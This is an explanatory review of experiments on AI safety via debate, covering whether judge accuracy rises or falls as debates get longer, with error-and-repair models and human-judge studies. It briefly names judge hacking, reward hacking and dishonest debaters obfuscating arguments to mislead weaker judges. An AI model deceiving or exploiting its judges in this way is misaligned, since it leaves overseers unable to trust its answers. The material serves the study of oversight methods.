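# Does Judging Get More or Less Accurate as AI Debates Get Longer and Deeper? The Experimental Evidence

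## What a debate is and what its depth can mean

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, human or machine, reads the arguments and decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a training method in which the systems debate repeatedly and are rewarded for winning. They hoped that the strategy that wins most often would be an honest one.

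In a debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, and then a judge picks the winner, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In the original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Many later experiments assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who says something false gives the opponent something easy to refute, so honesty is the safest policy. Irving and colleagues give an example about choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge would choose Bali if the debate stopped after the second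 statement, Alaska after the third, and Bali again after the fourth. The verdict can therefore depend on where the debate ends, and only experiments can settle whether lies are harder to defend than to refute.

### Hidden texts and lone consultants

Debate is meant for AI systems that are more capable than their judges, which makes it awkward to test with systems that aren't. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for greater ability. In their small experiment, two debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed, one per turn. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when two opposed debaters chose the six pixels.

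In a hidden-information setting, debaters can read or see something that the judge cannot. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories for this. Human debaters read the story, while human judges who had not read it learned about it from the arguments and from short passages that the software marked as genuine quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then used language models as the debaters.

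In this setting, each extra round gives the judge more of the story (up to about 1.8% of it, on average, in the experiment with human debaters) as well as more argument. Michael and colleagues point out that debaters with unlimited rounds could reveal the whole text. This does not apply when the judge sees everything from the start. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of task, using hidden articles for one and questions in mathematics, logic and science with nothing hidden for the other.

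To find out what an opponent contributes, experimenters also need a setup without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose, and designed it as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones and the model learns only to sound right. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

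Forcing the consultant to lie makes consultancy rather easy to beat. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a consultant free to choose its side would have picked the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so assigning sides makes it argue for wrong answers far more often than it otherwise would. Some studies therefore use open consultancy, where the model defends whichever answer it chooses.

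### Rounds, levels of critique and trees

People use "deeper" for several ways of extending a debate. In an invented example, Alice and Bob debate a story about a lighthouse keeper whose lamp goes out on the night a ship runs aground. Alice claims the keeper put the lamp out on purpose, and Bob says it was an accident. The judge has not read the story.

The simplest way to extend a debate is to add rounds. A turn is one speech by one side, and a round is one speech from each side. In round one, Alice quotes the line where the keeper lowers the wick, and Bob quotes a line about a storm breaking the lamp-room window. In round two, Alice replies that the window broke after the ship had struck, and Bob replies that the keeper lowered the wick every night to trim it. The judge reads the whole transcript and gives one verdict at the end. A second round doesn't necessarily go deeper than the first,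 since Bob could just quote the line about the window again. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates their human judges got wrong and found that debaters on the correct side often repeated old quotations when they could have brought new evidence.

Levels of critique work differently, because each new text has to be about the text before it. Alice submits her answer with her reasons. A level-one critique objects that lowering the wick shows nothing, since the keeper trims the lamp every night. A level-two critique objects to that critique, because in the story the keeper trims the lamp at dawn, and this was midnight. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. Their level-one critic reads the question and two candidate answers, then writes an assessment and an answer of its own. The level-two critic reads the same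 material plus a pair of level-one critiques, and so on. A verdict at level *n* takes roughly as much work as 2*n* + 1 plain answers. They conjecture that each level is easier to judge than the one below it, much as a manager can review a subordinate's assessment without redoing the job.

A tree of subclaims extends the debate by splitting the claim into smaller ones. Alice says that the keeper acted on purpose because the lamp would otherwise have burned until dawn, and because nobody else was in the tower. She supports the first reason with two more claims, that the tank was full at dusk and that a full tank lasts the night. Bob doubts that the lamp would have lasted, then doubts that the tank was full, so the judge needs to see only one sentence of the story. This tree has a depth of two, meaning two successive splits before somebody checks something directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues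 (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the same narrowing in a review of computer code. The dispute starts with a large code change and narrows to one function, then to one call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library is running, which a person can look up.

A debate follows only one path down such a tree, but an experiment can also examine every branch. The research organisation Ought (2020) showed each step of an argument to people who saw none of the other steps, and rejected the main claim if any step looked weak.

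These extensions sometimes coincide. In proposer-critic debate, a proposer model offers a solution, a critic evaluates or attacks it, and the proposer may add a rebuttal, so each new turn is also a new level of critique. But in the usual debate with assigned answers, both sides write their opening speeches at the same time, so the first round contains no criticism. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds as the minimum for reasonable interaction, because a debater can then attack in the second round and defend in the third.

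### Why the proposal needs depth

The case for debate is that a judge can settle a huge question by looking at a tiny part of it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below about a million, and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains and the judge checks whether it is prime. Twenty splits reduce a range of 1,048,576 numbers to one, and doubling the range adds one more split.

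One long sequential argument can take the same form. Alice states where things stand at the halfway point, and the two sides then dispute one of the two halves.

The number of rounds also matters in theory. In the mathematical version of the game, the judge is a fast but limited algorithm. Without debaters it can answer only the questions it can solve itself, but one debater lets it answer any question whose solution it can check. Each further alternation between the two sides adds another layer of "there is a move such that, for every reply…", so a fixed number of turns limits the judge to questions with a fixed number of layers. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play, and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory,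 however long it takes.

More recent theoretical results are also logarithmic, but they do not all measure the same quantity. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits that the judge has to read. For a computation made of *s* elementary logic gates, log₂(*s*) + 3 bits suffice. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name, which takes log₂(*s*) bits, then the disputed output and its two inputs. For a million gates, the total is about 23 bits. Measured in rounds, this debate is very shallow, because it consists of one speech and one challenge, although Alice's speech is as long as the whole computation. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge that never misreads a bit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between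 real language models behave this way.

In the newest protocol the logarithm belongs to the tree. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have Alice divide a claim into *q* subclaims and Bob choose one to pursue. After *d* such steps a human judges whatever is left, and in the standard setting *d* grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If in fact most do not, then at least a quarter of the papers on her supporting list are wrongly there, so Bob can pick one at random and catch her with a chance of at least one in four. (If she had claimed the barest majority, Bob could object that her argument hangs on every single paper, and she would lose.)

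With 99 papers at each step and a depth of three, the full tree has 970,299 endpoints. Bob's chance of arriving at a false one is at least 1 in 64. Running the debate many times compensates for those odds and still takes far less work than checking every endpoint. But even when everyone plays perfectly, each added level can lower the chance that a single run exposes the lie.

None of these results covers participants who make mistakes, and mistakes at each step might accumulate or cancel out. Most of the results also depend on the assumption that an honest debater can find the false branch. That assumption fails if a dishonest opponent splits an easy question into subclaims too hard for either side to check (the obfuscated arguments problem).

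### What the experiments measure, and how deep they go

Studies of debate report several outcomes. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposing model's solutions that are correct after the judge's verdicts are used to select solutions or train the model. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training signal, treats proposer accuracy as the outcome that matters most in the end. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. The F1 score for "correct" verdicts combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of correct solutions that the judge identifies, and the score for "incorrect" verdicts does the same for incorrect solutions. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely verdicts track the truth on a scale from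 −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. It is calculated from the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge approves and rejects.

The choice of measure makes a large difference. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 80%, but its macro-F1 is 0.44 and its Matthews correlation is zero. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses macro-F1 because consultancy tends to push judges towards agreement, and plain accuracy would reward them for it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model on a weaker model's verdicts, uses the Matthews correlation for a similar reason. It is meant to catch judge hacking, where a model wins more verdicts by exploiting the judge's weaknesses while its answers get no better.

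| Experiment | What grows | Range | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | rounds | 1 to 6 | judge accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | rounds | 1 or 3 | judge accuracy |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | rounds after the opening positions | 0 or 2 | macro-F1 |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | turns | 1 to 3 | Matthews correlation, proposer accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | turns | 1 to 3 | proposer accuracy |
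| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | levels of critique | 0 to 3 | accuracy of the answer at each level |
| Ought, 2020 | tree depth | 0 to 2 | accuracy, precision and recall of the combined verdict |

The results can't be plotted meaningfully on a single curve of accuracy against depth, because both are measured in different ways. A third turn, a third round and a third level of critique are different amounts of argument, and only some require anyone to answer the previous point. A judge who guesses between two answers scores 50% on accuracy and about zero on the Matthews correlation, while proposer accuracy has no comparable guessing level. Proposer accuracy and judge accuracy could even move in opposite directions. As a proposer improves, its remaining mistakes may be subtler, so the judge could become less accurate even as the solutions get better overall.

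The depths in the range column fall far short of twenty. Cost is part of the reason, at least for experiments that sample many replies at every turn. For each question, Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. Adding 20 replies to each rebuttal would take the count past a million. A single long transcript costs far less, so expense does less to explain why experiments stop at six rounds.

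## What accumulating error and correction would each predict

Two simple models turn the worry about accumulating mistakes into numerical predictions that an experiment could test. Their error rates are made up, so they illustrate the worry but don't provide evidence about debate. In one model a mistake is permanent, and in the other a later step can repair it.

### If mistakes are permanent

Suppose an argument has *d* steps, and each step goes wrong with probability *e* regardless of what came before. Then the probability that all the steps are right is (1 − *e*)ᵈ. For *e* = 0.05, this is 0.77 at five steps, 0.60 at ten and 0.36 at twenty.

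Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, invert the formula to find the number of steps at which the chance of finishing a task without a mistake drops to one half. This number is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *e*), which is between 13 and 14 steps at a 5% error rate and about 69 steps at 1%. They call the calculation illustrative because it assumes a constant, independent error rate and no self-correction. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), uses a continuous version, in which an agent has a fixed risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human.

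The formula gives the chance that the whole argument is sound, which is lower than the chance that the judge picks the right answer. If a judge with two options guesses whenever the argument contains a bad step, accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5(1 − *e*)ᵈ, or 0.89, 0.80 and 0.68 at the same three depths. So even if errors compound with no correction, the drop in accuracy could look fairly mild in a two-answer debate.

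### If later steps can repair them

We can model repair in a debate by tracking its "position", which is the verdict the judge would give if the debate stopped at that point. In the holiday example from Irving and colleagues, the position went from Bali to Alaska and back again.

Let *a*(*t*) be the chance that the position is right after *t* steps. Each step spoils a right position with probability *e* and repairs a wrong one with probability *r*, so

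*a*(*t* + 1) = *a*(*t*)(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*(*t*))*r*.

The first term counts right positions that survive the step, and the second counts wrong ones that the step fixes. Accuracy stops changing at *r*/(*e* + *r*), where as many positions go wrong as get fixed. Each step multiplies the distance to that level by 1 − *e* − *r*.

With *e* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.20, the plateau is 0.80. If a debate's position is certain to be right at the start, its chance of being right falls to 0.85 after five steps. If that chance starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.75 after five steps. Only the starting chance differs between the two cases, and the debaters and the judge are equally error-prone in both.

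In this model, the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute means hoping that *r* is larger than *e*. If the two are equal, the plateau is 0.5, and accuracy on a two-way verdict drifts to chance wherever it starts. If *e* is larger, more debate eventually makes the judge less accurate than guessing. For example, with *e* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.05, the plateau is 0.20.

| Model | Start | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Shape |
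|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.05, no repair | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 | decline towards zero |
| *e* = 0.05, *r* = 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | decline, then plateau |
| *e* = 0.05, *r* = 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | flat |
| *e* = 0.05, *r* = 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | rise, then plateau |
| *e* = *r* = 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.56 | decline towards chance |

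The predictions of the models that start at 1.00 differ greatly at twenty steps but are almost indistinguishable at three, where many debate experiments stop. Telling 0.86 from 0.88 would take roughly 1,200 three-step debates, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

The repair model has predicted accuracy well in a simpler setting, where a single language model revises its own answers. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the two rates in one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the observed curves. With one small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, they also set the starting accuracy by hand at values from 0% to 100%, and accuracy always converged to the same level. When they prompted that model with "Are you sure?" on school maths problems,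 accuracy started above its plateau and fell towards it. In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same equation on five maths benchmarks, and their predicted plateaus differed from the observed ones by 2.88 percentage points on average.

I'd expect a worse fit in debate, though.

In both studies the model saw only the question and its own previous answer, so older mistakes could not influence it. A debater or judge usually sees the whole transcript.

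### How the assumptions can fail

Both models assume that *e* and *r* stay constant. Sinha and colleagues tested something close to this by giving language models every number to add in advance and asking them to keep a running total. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were better at handling a long record, but mistakes in it still made them less accurate. Mistakes did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

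*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for such an effect, without fitted values, in which each past error adds to the risk of the next. With a base risk of 5% and a carry-over coefficient of 0.1, the risk reaches about 12% by the tenth step. This does not change (1 − *e*)ᵈ, because an argument that already contains a mistake has already failed. It matters more for repair. If a transcript full of mistakes cut *r* from 0.20 to 0.10, the plateau would fall from 0.80 to 0.67.

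In a debate, the rates also depend on who is speaking. Suppose the honest side only repairs the position and the dishonest side only spoils it, at the rates used above. Accuracy then eventually alternates between 0.83 after an honest turn and 0.79 after a dishonest one. Adding a single turn therefore changes which side speaks last as well as the length of the debate.

The rates also depend on both models in the exchange. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gave one model another's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve them again. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 got 27% of its right answers wrong and corrected 40% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. After seeing Llama's solutions, Mistral got 6% of its right answers wrong and corrected 80% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Rates measured with one pair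 of debaters may therefore be a poor guide to another pair.

Questions differ too, and averaging over them can create a trend that no single question has. For example, half of all arguments might have a constant 2% risk of failing at each step and the other half a constant 20% risk, with no repair. The average risk among arguments still intact would then fall from 11% at the first step to 4.5% at the tenth, because most of the high-risk arguments would already have failed.

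This has caused problems in the study of AI agents. Ord later concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the kind of curve behind such conclusions can't show that risk falls, because constant or rising risks can produce the same curve when tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao then used repeated runs of the same tasks and found evidence against a constant or falling risk for five frontier models in one data release. That finding depends on assumptions that the data can't verify.

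The no-repair formula also assumes a single path on which every step matters equally. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a few key decisions determine whether a long text is right. If only three of twenty steps carry a 5% risk and the others are safe, the chance of success is 0.86, compared with 0.36 if all twenty carry that risk. Their paper reviews other people's results and doesn't fit the model to data, but the idea suits debate, where a round of repeated quotations may add no step that could go wrong.

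Voting among several independent attempts at each step can nearly eliminate the decay in accuracy. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the strategy for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and had it solve a version with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they called the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every alternative. The system made no mistakes. By their formula, the same voting rule would raise the chance that every step of a twenty-step argument is correct from 0.36 to above 0.99, given a 5% error rate per step.

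Voting only works if the right move is the most likely one and the calls don't all make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and they reduced the problem by discarding overlong or badly formatted replies. Two debaters with similar training might well make the same mistakes as each other.

An argument can also have more support than it needs. In the example from Li and colleagues, a claim needs the support of most of 99 papers. If 66 support it, the claim still holds even if 16 of those are wrong, whereas in a tree where every step is necessary, a single error would defeat the main claim.

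Finally, greater depth can make each step easier. Five steps with a 10% error rate all succeed 59% of the time, while ten smaller steps with a 2.5% error rate all succeed 78% of the time. Accuracy can therefore rise with depth without any correction. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study a related trade-off in chains of supervision, where each model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. They calculate the number of levels that gives the best chance of success. For debate, the best chance is 51.7% when the final system is 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess.

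### Why the shape of a curve doesn't reveal its cause

Accuracy can stay flat while new errors keep occurring, as long as corrections offset them. At the 0.80 plateau, each step makes four correct positions wrong and four wrong positions correct in every hundred debates, so 8% of the verdicts change without affecting overall accuracy.

Before-and-after totals do not show these changes. Reitich cites a published result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. It might have spoiled eight correct answers and repaired none, or spoiled seventeen and repaired all nine that were wrong. The high starting score made a loss likely in either case. A model that starts at 75% breaks even only if it repairs wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils correct ones, and at 95% the ratio rises to nineteen. *When Should LLMs Trust Their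 Own Revisions?* (2026) raises the same concern about reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly and so have few mistakes left to repair.

A falling curve doesn't prove compounding either. Accuracy would also decline if a judge misread long transcripts more often than short ones, even if no debater's mistake affected a later step. Two different processes can also produce the same curve. In one, each step has a 5% chance of ruining the argument for good, after which the judge guesses. In the other, each step has a 2.5% chance of flipping the position, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If both start at 100% accuracy, accuracy after t steps is 0.5 + 0.5(0.95)ᵗ in each.

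Even a good fit to the no-repair formula is not conclusive. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older or smaller models on chains of dependent steps, and a constant-risk curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and the models rarely recovered after a mistake. Mittal interprets the fall as a rising risk of error at each step. But accuracy per step would also fall if the risk of a new mistake stayed constant and early mistakes carried forward, making later answers count as wrong.

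## Experiments with human judges

Experiments with human judges provide little evidence on the effect of debate length. Only one of the main debate experiments compared verdicts on the same questions at two lengths, and its debates had at most two rounds. Of the others, one used a single round, two used three rounds, and one let the judges decide when to stop. Ought's experiment with trees of subclaims varied depth in a different sense. There is more evidence on whose mistakes lead to wrong verdicts and on how often judges change their minds.

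### One round, then two

The earliest of these experiments gave judges a single argument from each side. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about them. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quoted snippets. The writers didn't respond to each other. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had 90 seconds to pick an answer and could see the full story.

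For each judgement, the judge saw the story alone, the story and snippets, or the story, snippets and arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Judges' accuracy on these questions was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets added, and 71.7% with both snippets and arguments added. On the other questions, judges were also slightly less accurate when they saw the arguments than when they saw only the story and snippets.

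Judges slightly favored longer arguments. Ten extra words made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer an argument supported, and an extra snippet added 4.2 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so this preference did not help judges find the right answer.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that their debates needed rebuttals. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), kept the stories, questions and opening arguments and added counter-arguments by newly hired writers. (A "turn" in this paper is a full round, with a speech from each side.) The 16 judges were the more accurate half of a pilot group, and had five minutes per verdict with the story available. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after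 the counter-arguments. For comparison, they also judged questions twice with snippets but no arguments.

Judges could abstain, and the researchers tried two payment schemes. The first made abstaining worthwhile for a judge less than 60% sure of the answer, and the second raised that threshold to 75%.

| Abstain below | Judges saw | Right at first verdict | Right at second verdict | Change in points |
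|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% | −0.6 |
| 60% sure | snippets only | 74.8% | 74.8% | 0.0 |
| 75% sure | snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 64.7% | +4.1 |
| 75% sure | snippets only | 63.3% | 66.7% | +3.4 |

The judges in the third row improved in the second round, but judges who read no arguments improved almost as much on their second attempt, so only 0.7 points of the gain can be attributed to the counter-arguments. The share of wrong verdicts in that row stayed at 13.3%, so the whole net gain came from fewer abstentions. The statistical analysis found no effect of the arguments, of the second verdict or of the two combined, but with so few judges it could easily have missed a modest effect.

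The counter-arguments were reasonably good. The researchers rated a sample of them out of ten, and the right side's average rose from 7.5 for opening arguments to 7.9 for counter-arguments, while the wrong side's fell from 7.2 to 7.1. About nine in ten counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. The right side's advantage therefore grew slightly in the second round, but the judges' verdicts did not become more accurate.

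Michael and colleagues suggest that one reason is that judges who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debaters and pay little attention to the arguments. If so, we can infer little from the two-round result about judges who see only the debate.

### Letting the judge stop the debate

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story and removed the limit on rounds. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from a university debate team, served as both debaters and judges. After each round, the judge wrote comments or questions, gave a probability for each answer, and chose whether to stop or continue.

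The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge assigned to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a well-calibrated judge expects to score −0.47 at 90% confidence and −0.40 at 92%. That gain of 0.07 exceeds the 0.05 penalty for one more round, so it was worth continuing even for a small improvement in confidence.

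Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a statistically significant difference. The debates averaged 2.7 rounds and the consultancies 4.0. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy was 78% in debates averaging 3.8 rounds and 80% in consultancies averaging 4.2. Judges were most accurate in the set-up with the fewest rounds, but this is weak evidence against long debates because the set-ups also differed in who was speaking. In debates, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters, so four rounds with GPT-4 could contain less evidence than three with a person.

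In one published transcript, the verdict depended on when the debate stopped. The question was why a Soviet spy named Pashkov sold weapons to two Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. After the first round, the judge gave the right answer a probability of 30%, so stopping there would have produced the wrong verdict. In the second round, the honest debater answered the judge's questions about the evidence, and the judge raised the probability to 60%. In the third, the honest debater quoted a passage where Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge then raised the probability to 99%, partly because the honest side's evidence came later in the story and the opponent hadn't contested it.

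In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant argued for the wrong answer for eleven rounds. The judge stayed at or near 50% for most of them, asked for passages from the beginning and end of the story, and chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts to illustrate the contrast, so they aren't typical. Still, they show why a round of debate is hardly comparable to a round of consultancy, because nobody in the consultancy had a reason to mention the invoice in the car.

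In 25% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge switched sides and stopped at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues conclude that judges often stop too early, and suggest requiring an extra round in both situations. But at 84% accuracy there were only about 25 wrong verdicts, so these percentages represent roughly six debates and two debates. The error analysis also covers only wrong verdicts. If judges reached many of their right verdicts after one round too, stopping that early may not be especially risky.

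Letting debaters decide when to stop worked no better. In pilot debates that ended when both sides agreed, the honest debater often overestimated the strength of the case and stopped too soon. At other times, debaters got drawn into repeating the same dispute.

The open-ended format may also have changed what debaters said. Michael and colleagues argue that debaters have a reason not to lie if they might always face another reply, whereas the last speaker in a fixed-length debate is safe from rebuttal. On this view, a debate that happens to stop after two rounds differs from one that everyone knew would last two rounds, even if the transcripts are equally long.

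### Why accuracy at each length could mislead

In their main results, Michael and colleagues report one accuracy figure for each set-up, with no separate figures for debates of one, two or three rounds. Comparing accuracy by number of rounds would not isolate the effect of length, because the judges chose when to stop, so the short and long debates are about different questions.

In a made-up example, 60 of 100 questions are easy and 40 are hard. After one round, judges are right on 95% of the easy questions, feel confident and stop. On the hard ones they are right 55% of the time, feel unsure and ask for two more rounds, which raise their accuracy to 75%. The extra rounds therefore raise overall accuracy from 79% to 87%. But comparing the three-round debates (75%) with the one-round debates (95%) would make longer debates look 20 points less accurate, because judges asked for more rounds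 only on the hard questions.

The bias can also make short debates look worse than they should, because careless judges may stop early and make more mistakes. Judges may also give up on unproductive debates. Participants' advice for dealing with GPT-4 included ending the session with low confidence if it wasn't yielding much information. A set of short debates could therefore mix easy questions with hopeless ones, so we can't tell in advance which way the comparison would be biased.

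Michael and colleagues recorded the judge's probability after every round, which solves part of the problem because researchers can follow the same debate as it develops. But a debate went to a fourth round only if the judge was still undecided after the third, so the effect of a fourth round in those debates may not generalize to the others. To measure the effect of length, researchers would have to assign the number of rounds at random, or run every debate for a fixed number of rounds and ask for a verdict along the way. Parrish and colleagues took the second approach in their two-round experiment, which needed a snippets-only condition to separate the effect of more argument from the effect of judging a second time.

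### Three fixed rounds, and whose mistakes decide the verdict

Khan and colleagues avoided the stopping problem by having their model debaters argue for exactly three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech and 900 per transcript. In the static version, the judge read the finished debate. In the interactive version, the judge could also comment or ask questions after each round. They recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers, without checking whether those answers were correct.

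These judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six, but only with model judges. The 88% their human judges reached with three rounds can't be compared with the 84% that Michael and colleagues found at an average of 2.7 rounds, because the debaters, judges and speech limits all differed.

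Both groups of researchers reviewed the debates that their human judges got wrong and looked for causes. A single debate could have several causes, so the percentages overlap.

| Cause of a wrong verdict in debate | Khan and colleagues (model debaters) | Michael and colleagues (human debaters) |
|---|---|---|
| Debater on the correct side chose or used evidence poorly | 67% | 46% |
| Failure to answer the opponent | 26% | 21% |
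| Judge overlooked a clear argument or was inattentive | 25% | 38% |

In both studies, the most common cause of wrong verdicts was the honest debater's failure to use the evidence well. With model debaters, this was far more common than any error by the judge. With human debaters, the causes were more evenly spread, with judges following a false intuition in 29% of the wrong verdicts and stopping after one round in 25%. Better judging alone would therefore still leave many mistakes, particularly in debates between models like those Khan and colleagues used.

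Most of these are missed repairs, in which the judge leans towards the wrong answer and the honest debater doesn't quote the passage in the story that would correct this. This matters for the question of accumulating error because it means a low repair rate *r* in the repair model. An extra round gives the honest debater another chance to quote the passage, but it will not help if the debater quotes the same lines again.

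Mistakes that spread to later steps look much rarer. The clearest candidates are about two debates in Michael and colleagues' experiment, or 8% of those judged wrongly, in which the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. A judge who sees this can lose trust in everything else the debater says. Judges in that experiment tended to turn strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to.

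These tallies come only from lost debates, and honest debaters may overlook good evidence just as often in debates they win. The percentages therefore don't measure how many verdicts would change if a particular fault disappeared.

### The same judges before and after a debate

Neither error table shows how often a debate leads a judge to abandon a right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by asking people for a verdict before and after the debate. The 507 human judgements covered ten scientific and technological subjects, including supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of organs. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or gave up research into them as unviable. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges. Two copies of Claude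 Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with up to 100 words per speech, and each participant read one debate.

Among 92 people who only read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 who questioned a single consultant for three rounds, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Two further groups read a debate, answered again and then deliberated, meaning they discussed the question and answered a third time. One group deliberated with other people and the second with two language models.

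Converting the published percentages back into numbers of people gives rough estimates of *e*, the share of right verdicts that became wrong during a stage, and *r*, the share of wrong verdicts that became right.

| Stage | Judges | Right before | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right after | *e* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, no deliberation afterwards | 92 | 38 | 4 | 19 | 53 | 11% | 35% |
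| Debate, before talking with people | 127 | 66 | 7 | 21 | 80 | 11% | 34% |
| Debate, before talking with models | 105 | 53 | 14 | 18 | 57 | 26% | 35% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 18 | 16 | 39 | 44% | 41% |
| Deliberation with people | 127 | 80 | 7 | 6 | 79 | 9% | 13% |
| Deliberation with models | 105 | 57 | 6 | 9 | 60 | 11% | 19% |

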